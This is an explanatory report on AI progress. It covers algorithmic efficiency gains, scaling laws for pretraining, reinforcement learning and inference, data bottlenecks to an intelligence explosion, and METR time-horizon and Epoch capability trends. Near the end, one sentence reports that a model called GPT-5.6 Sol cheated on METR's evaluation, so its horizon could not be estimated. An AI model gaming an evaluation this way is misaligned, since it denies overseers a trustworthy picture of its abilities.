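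In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which kind produced the past decade's progress. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a small *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern parts for older ones, one at a time. The parts included how the network keeps track of word order, how it keeps its internal values in a stable range, the function each artificial neuron applies, and the rules for adjusting the parameters during training. Most of the modern parts had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from the transformer itself, should have made the modern model 21.7 times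 as efficient as its predecessor, but the measured figure was 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for the improvements left untested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

They then trained models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to see whether the gains grew with scale. A transformer with four of its parts replaced by older versions improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the gains from the newer parts barely depended on scale. The transformer's predecessor, the *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), reads text one word at a time and improved noticeably more slowly with compute. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the amount of compute developers used in 2017 and projected a gap of about 77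 times.

The benefit of changing how developers use their compute also turned out to depend on scale. Advice published in 2020 recommended using most of any additional compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and the training data only 1.9 times larger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow in equal proportion. The choice makes little difference for small models, but the older advice becomes less efficient as scale increases.

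At the scale of 2023 models, the contributions compare with the earlier estimate as follows.

| Source of progress | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Not explained | 6.5 times | 2.7 |
| Total in the earlier estimate | 22,000 times | 14.4 |

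Two ideas account for more than ten of the fourteen doublings, and the value of both depends on how much compute is available. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount of compute, algorithms improved perhaps twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over a decade.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation, since the 2023 models used tens of thousands of times more compute than the largest model in the experiments. If the difference in slope between the two designs were 25% smaller or larger, the explained total of 3,360 could be as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest contributors throughout that range, so the broad conclusion is more secure than the individual numbers. The experiments also stop at 2023 and leave out training data.

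*Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged scale-dependent progress of this kind negligible, because allowing for it did not help explain the data on published models. But in those data, later models nearly always had both more compute and newer methods. Gundlach and colleagues could vary design and compute separately, so their evidence is stronger on this point.

### What this does to measured returns

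Gundlach and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that makes no discoveries and trains the same modern design with more compute each year. Its software efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the modern design's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale, but it doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer. This is a problem for estimating r from past progress, because a regression that used the LSTM as its baseline would count gains from added compute as gains from research.

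Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what could happen when compute stops growing. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, from 100 to 1,000, leaves capability at 10,000 unless T also increases.

The real loss is probably much smaller. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all the progress at that fixed level of compute came from the switch to transformers, so it would have been even slower without that discovery.

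In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that if progress at constant training compute were half as fast, the estimate of r would also halve, which "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, for example, would reduce it from 1.89 to about 0.9. But Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a cut to nine-sixteenths because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, so halving it would count much of the same effect twice.

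Tadepalli's low estimate of progress is much harsher, because it includes only the scale-independent gain of 2.6 times over eleven years, or about 9% a year. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, that would put r near 0.1. But this is too pessimistic a forecast for a company with an enormous, fixed stock of chips, because a new idea as good as the transformer would bring it a large gain at once, even if the gain then stopped growing.

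The benefits of more recent methods may also depend on scale. Tillman cites estimates that *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7 to 20 in large models. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the main technique behind reasoning models, seems to work poorly in small models because they rarely find a correct answer to learn from. Nobody has measured how the benefit of this technique changes with compute.

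Tillman doesn't think this rules out a software explosion. If different ideas become useful at each new level of compute, those available at a future level might be far better than those of the past decade. An explosion that began after several more years of data centre construction could then find improvements that would be useless today. This is possible, but it mostly replaces one uncertain extrapolation with a wider range of guesses.

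### Whether small experiments can find big ideas

A researcher with little computing power could miss an idea whose advantage grows with scale, because the advantage looks modest in a small model. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might even make small models worse. This problem would be severe for automated researchers, because a huge number of them would share a fixed stock of chips.

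Yet the history of AI advances is more encouraging. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop. The three largest advances the post identified had all started at tiny scale. The commenter thought that small experiments with careful analysis of scaling might be enough to find the modern versions too.

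Gundlach and colleagues' work supports the commenter. Their final experiments took three days on eight older chips, which was enough to show that transformers gain more from compute than LSTMs do. But they already knew which design would win. Automated researchers would have to measure slopes for thousands of unproven ideas, and small errors in a slope become large errors in the predicted value. They could probably produce a good shortlist from small experiments, but they would still need large ones to choose from it.

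In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, released on 18 November 2026, Tillman and Davidson discussed the problem of small experiment budgets. They noted that AI companies hold the data that would settle such questions, and argued for publishing it. They also discussed how far software could improve before reaching its limits. One estimate applies the Chinchilla formula to the brain and concludes that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman doubts this estimate, with good reason, since DeepMind fitted the formula to language models that were nothing like such a brain.

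### Whether the data would run out

Training also needs data, which companies can't get more of just by adding AI researchers. In a September 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Davidson distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage of different skills. He doesn't expect quantity to stop a software explosion, because more efficient software needs less data to get the same result, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

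Data quality is a more serious problem. Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work, but this only brings the data up to the level of the best human work. To go further, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or building harder practice tasks. Both take compute, so a shortage of good data would partly turn into more demand for the chips that experiments need.

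Coverage could fail in a way that Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". AI systems learn today's research methods from millions of articles, forum answers and pieces of code. When they invent a new method, no such material exists for it, and they learn much less from a single paper than a person would. They might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind on the new ones they invent. They could write the missing material themselves, but this would take resources.

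Davidson argues that these problems would slow an explosion without preventing acceleration. In the standard model, they would lower the constant that sets the overall speed and leave r unchanged. If every step takes 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter will continue to do so. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

This works only if the handicap stays the same. If each improvement in data is harder than the last, the delay grows with every step, which has the same effect as a lower r. Davidson expects the handicap to be roughly constant but has no measurements to show it. He points out, though, that data in many fields have already come close to the human level, apparently without a slowdown.

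Data might matter more once the research is done. An AI that is superb at AI research would still have to learn accountancy or plumbing, and today's systems need far more examples than people do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that learning from fewer examples will probably take new paradigms, and that optimists such as Davidson expect these to arrive quickly because human learning proves it is possible. If they arrive, the remaining data could be fairly quick to collect. Davidson calculates that a thousand people in one occupation, recording their work for four months, would produce about 300 years of experience, though he is less sure that their employers would share the recordings.

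## What another tenfold of computing power buys

A company with more chips can run more experiments, but it can also train a larger model with its existing methods. The gain from the larger model is a return to compute rather than research, so it isn't a measure of r. Researchers can measure this return much more precisely than r, though, because they can train a series of models that differ only in size, data and compute.

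### How error falls as compute grows

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of the theory, gives the basic scaling law:

loss = floor + constant / C^α

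C is training compute. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no predictor could know every next word. The loss above the floor is reducible, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

The exponents are small. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which cuts it by about 11%. The table continues the calculation from a reducible loss of 1.

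| Compute | Reducible loss | Cut from the latest tenfold | Cut per unit of compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |

Bostrom's remark that returns to scaling are unlikely to start diminishing implies that they have not yet diminished. For loss, that is true only if gains are measured proportionally, since each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same share of the remaining loss. Returns per chip or per dollar have diminished from the beginning, by a factor of about eleven with each row of the table. The remark is easier to defend as a claim about what people can do with the models, which the formula does not describe.

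Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the exponent of 0.05 in 2020, along with 0.076 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Their result was influential because the same curve held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could forecast a large model's loss from those of smaller ones. Toby Ord was less impressed by the slope, and points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss in Kaplan's data, from 6 to 3, took a million times the compute.

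Yet people spent enormous sums on the strength of the same curve. Ord thinks they did so because there was a lot of room to increase spending and the possible reward was a system that could do much of the world's work. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. At α = 0.05, that cuts the reducible loss by only about 19%, but users noticed the difference.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the picture in 2022 with the Chinchilla result on balancing model size and data. In fits of this kind, size and data each have their own exponent. If both are 0.3, the exponent for compute is 0.15 when size and data are well balanced, and a tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by 29%. That is much more than 11%, but it applies only to the loss above the floor. If the total loss starts at 3 and the floor is 1.5, the first three tenfold increases cut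 the total by 15%, 12% and 10%. Ord noticed that DeepMind's own curve flattens in this way, and counted it as even worse scaling than Kaplan's.

Both fits are now mainly of historical interest because they solve a problem developers no longer face. Kaplan and Hoffmann asked how to reach the lowest loss for a given training budget, assuming no shortage of fresh text. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer because it will be cheaper to run. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists several newer scaling laws that account for this or for the mixture of data. Fresh text has also become scarce. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to repeated or paraphrased text by working out how much fresh text each such token is worth. The value levels off, so extra compute eventually achieves little without new data.

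Researchers also disagree about how far to trust laws fitted to small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found such laws unreliable and hard to reproduce. But in its own tests, with careful tuning, the pattern appeared even in models with a few million parameters, though extrapolating from them still required caution.

Better methods and data lower the whole curve, so a developer can sometimes get the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power without using more of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small version of the experiment that Ho and Whitfill had proposed to separate the effects of methods and data. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With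 a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they are worth about 44 times the compute, or a little over one and a half tenfold increases in six years. The budget was tiny by the standards of leading companies, so the experiment could easily have missed recipes that help only at larger scales.

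### When every step has to succeed

Loss is an average over single tokens, while much of the value of AI lies in tasks with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, and it has even odds of completing

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy, H is 69. At 99.9%, it is 693. On a benchmark of single questions, the second model would look 0.9 percentage points better, but it can attempt tasks ten times as long.

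*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. The table shows the accuracy a model needs for each doubling of the task length it can manage.

| Steps completed with even odds | Accuracy needed per step | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 |
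| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 |

Anyone who tracked the last column would conclude that progress was dying out, although task length doubles in every row.

When errors are rare, the task length H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so doubling the length always requires halving the error rate. If errors per step fell only as fast as Kaplan's loss, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by about 12%, and doubling their length would take a million times the compute. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown far faster than that, so the loss curve alone does not explain the gain. Either errors per step must have fallen much faster than loss, or models must have become better at catching their own mistakes.

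The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Ord found some support for this in real tasks. Summarising his work in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he writes that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person can explain why AI agents do worse on longer tasks. But Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption directly and found that it failed for many models.

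### Errors that breed further errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that required no knowledge or planning, so that models could fail only through careless execution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues began with seven open models of between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. However, they declined to fit a scaling law because they had no more than four sizes from any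 one family.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To test whether the length of the conversation alone explained this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, and it dropped further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. A model is more likely to make a mistake when the conversation contains its earlier mistakes, perhaps because pretraining teaches it to produce text similar to what came before.

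More pretraining compute did not solve this problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Reasoning removed the effect, and versions of Qwen3 that think before answering kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. The improvement could come from training these models to reach a correct result, not just a likely continuation, or from the models not rereading their earlier reasoning.

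Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one go. When asked to add up the values of many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could not handle more than six without reasoning. Among models that reasoned, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a short program could do the sum perfectly. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers reliably is necessary for long projects but far from sufficient. People doing real work can also undo mistakes, which the scoring did not allow. The finding most relevant to returns is that models of similar size differed enormously depending on whether they reasoned, so pretraining compute is only one of the things a developer can scale.

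### Returns to reinforcement learning

Developers teach models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on how the results depend on compute. They measured the share of unseen mathematics problems that a model solved, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

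pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and M is 1,000 chip-hours and B is 1, it reaches 24% after 100 hours, 40% after 1,000, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The three tenfold increases add 16, 16 and 3 points.

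Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the model and recipe. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other choices affected only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that did best with little compute fell behind when more was used, so small RL experiments can be misleading, just as small pretraining experiments can.

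Part of the flattening comes from the measure itself, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. A plateau on one set of problems may just mean that the developer needs harder ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to small RL runs, calls such plateaus saturation, meaning that the run has already amplified nearly all the success the model was capable of on that task.

Most researchers don't have enough compute to reach the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the runs almost perfectly. Extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning, so neither curve is good evidence about what ten or a hundred times the RL compute would do.

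How much RL achieves also depends on the pretraining before it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then ran RL on puzzles. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. Lower pretraining loss also predicted a higher score after RL. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

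As the total compute budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. Pretraining helped most at first, but as its returns fell, it made sense to shift more of the budget to RL. This is one reason a developer can keep making progress despite diminishing returns on any single kind of compute.

Shen and colleagues also looked at whether RL teaches anything new. It clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. In the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16, which suggests that RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But on hard puzzles it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never played before. (It strengthened some wrong ones too.)

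### Returns to thinking for longer

A developer can also use compute when the model answers, usually by letting it write out more reasoning. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares this *inference* compute with RL compute, using charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. On a set of difficult school mathematics problems, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the o1 model's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase ten-thousandfold to raise the score from 20% to 80%. The curve for a later model, o3, was roughly consistent with this.

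Combining these slopes with earlier estimates for pretraining, Ord arrived at a rough exchange rate.

| Kind of compute | Increase that matches 100 times the pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times |
| Inference | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling up RL was nevertheless cheap at first, because companies started with so little of it. If RL compute goes from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total cost of training rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute makes training 5.5 times as expensive. In October 2025, Ord believed that xAI had reached that point and that its rivals were close, and he concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. Companies could still scale up inference, but they pay for that compute again with every answer.

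Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both parts of the argument. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to read slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better RL methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' data, the best recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as that of a common older one. The inference cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost.

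Epoch AI has the stronger argument about cost, because a cost that falls fivefold a year is not much of a long-term limit. Its doubts about the RL estimate are also reasonable, but they only make the ten-thousandfold figure uncertain and don't provide an alternative. Nobody outside the companies has measured the slope for a leading model in 2026.

Inference bills can rise because AI spends more on the same task or because it takes on bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two. A week-long project needs more tokens than an hour-long one, just as it needs more wages. If the AI's bill and the human's wages both grow fortyfold, AI is no worse a deal than before. Redwood Research suspects that most of 2025's progress lowered the cost of using AI for tasks of a given length, although some results, such as gold-medal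 scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably came from using much more compute per problem.

### Whether pretraining has slowed down

In late 2024, news reports claimed that larger pretraining runs were no longer bringing worthwhile gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Ord also wrote that October that pretraining had stalled.

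New data from OpenAI make that view hard to maintain. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining. It tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which they had not seen. The loss is given as *log-perplexity*, and a fall of 0.1 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 10% higher. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that there was no plateau.

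The graph plots loss against dates, though, not compute. It shows that pretraining is improving faster, but not that a tenfold increase in compute yields a larger improvement than it used to. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used for each model.

More chips are unlikely to explain all of the change. Under a power law with a fixed exponent, making loss fall seven times as fast takes seven times as many tenfold increases in compute each year. If effective compute in pretraining had grown only threefold a year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 2,000-fold. Part of the change could be a one-off catch-up. Companies held back from very large models after GPT-4.5, so the earlier trend may understate what they could have achieved, and a jump to much larger models would then make loss fall much faster. Better data and methods probably also contributed, perhaps including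 some that AI helped to find. A few months of data can't separate these causes, but they do show that OpenAI's models had not reached the floor in 2025.

Loss on one company's code is also a narrow measure. A developer might lower it by adding more code to the training data, without making the model better at anything else. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that the acceleration is remarkable but warn that developers could game the measure. Someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, for instance, and it would presumably score badly.

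Models can also become more capable without a lower pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to RL. The apparent plateau of 2024 and 2025 was therefore real for these two models' loss, but it hid one of the largest improvements of the period.

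## Whether measured capabilities are improving faster

Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 did not show up in pretraining loss, so researchers studying whether AI is improving faster mostly look at what finished models can do. They rely on two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both have risen faster since about 2024. It is harder to tell whether the rise is still speeding up, and neither measure tracks how much effort it took.

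### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them by spring 2026, into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI used it question by question for a similar index of mathematical ability:

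chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best match the known results. The ECI fits the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI can then compare a model tested on one benchmark with a model tested on another, as long as other models were tested on both.

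Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and a is 1.

| Year | Ability | Score on an easy benchmark (b = 0) | Score on a hard benchmark (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

The yearly gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3 on the easy benchmark and grows from 3 to 23 on the hard one, even though ability rises by the same amount each year.

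Epoch AI's units of ability are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on this scale of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lead comes from mathematics, while Fable 5.1 is ahead of it on software, 167 to 164. Which model ranks first therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks.

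### Difficulty measured in human time

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes skilled humans. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

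Early estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 put its horizon at 14 hours for 50% success and 1 hour for 80%. The odds of success are therefore even at 14 hours and four to one at 1 hour, so on the fitted curve they fall by a factor of four each time a task gets 14 times longer. Extrapolating to a 196-hour task gives the model a 20% chance of success, but METR had no tasks anywhere near that long to test this.

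A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

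Researchers normally plot the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time makes a straight line. On a linear scale, the same data would curve steeply upwards. "Acceleration" in time horizons therefore usually means that the doubling time is getting shorter, which is a stronger claim than saying that the horizon grows by more hours each year than the year before.

Even a shorter doubling time could result from the choice of measure. Under the formula from the previous section, in which one mistake ruins a task, cutting errors per step from 4% to 3%, 2% and then 1% lengthens the horizon from 17 steps to 23, 34 and 69. The error rate falls by one percentage point each time, but the horizon grows by 34%, then 51%, then 101%. Many people expect something like this eventually. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports the argument that an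 AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. One of his readers objected that junior programmers can often handle a project of a few weeks but can't lead one that lasts years.

### Testing the curves on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by comparing how well eight curves fit four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. One curve was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third allowed a single bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards, ranging from one that was almost straight to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date.

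A flexible curve can nearly always match past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any one observation changed which curve predicted best, and whether the result came from companies releasing models more often. The main conclusions held in both checks.

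Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they arrived in 2024, and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. But several of the upward curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

That leaves open the most important question, which is whether progress changed pace once and then held steady, as the pair of lines implies, or keeps speeding up, as the hyperbola implies. The two curves can look almost the same over six months. The pair of lines also had an advantage that the test did not remove, because when Epoch AI chose that curve, it already knew that reasoning models had been a turning point.

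WeirdML V2 results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

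### How METR's doubling time fell

METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimate with a larger set of tasks, and another update followed in November 2026.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
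|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

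Part of the speed-up in January came from a change in the test's tasks. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones makes the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new set is better, but the revision shows that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

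Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the November figure, the most recent, for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after adding much longer tasks to the set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

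A doubling time of 3.6 months makes progress nearly twice as fast as the seven-month trend, but it is slightly longer than the 89 days that METR estimated in January. The two estimates come from different tasks, so the difference doesn't show a slowdown. The estimates do indicate that the doubling time fell around 2024 and has not clearly fallen since, which fits Epoch AI's pair of lines better than a curve that keeps bending.

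A forecast from January 2026, described in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), gives a fairer test than any curve fitted afterwards. Cotra calculated that the old trend would bring the time horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but guessed 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The actual result, about a working week or 40 hours, is around that 80th percentile and about twice what the old trend implied.

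### Running out of long tasks

Models have improved faster than METR can write tests for them. METR's new January set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the set was already nearly saturated.

When a model passes almost every long task, its estimated horizon depends on the few it fails and becomes very uncertain. Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. METR could not give a reliable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

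METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Horizons moved by as much as a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time more. For example, if METR had used stronger professionals for its harder tasks, it would have underestimated the long tasks most, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

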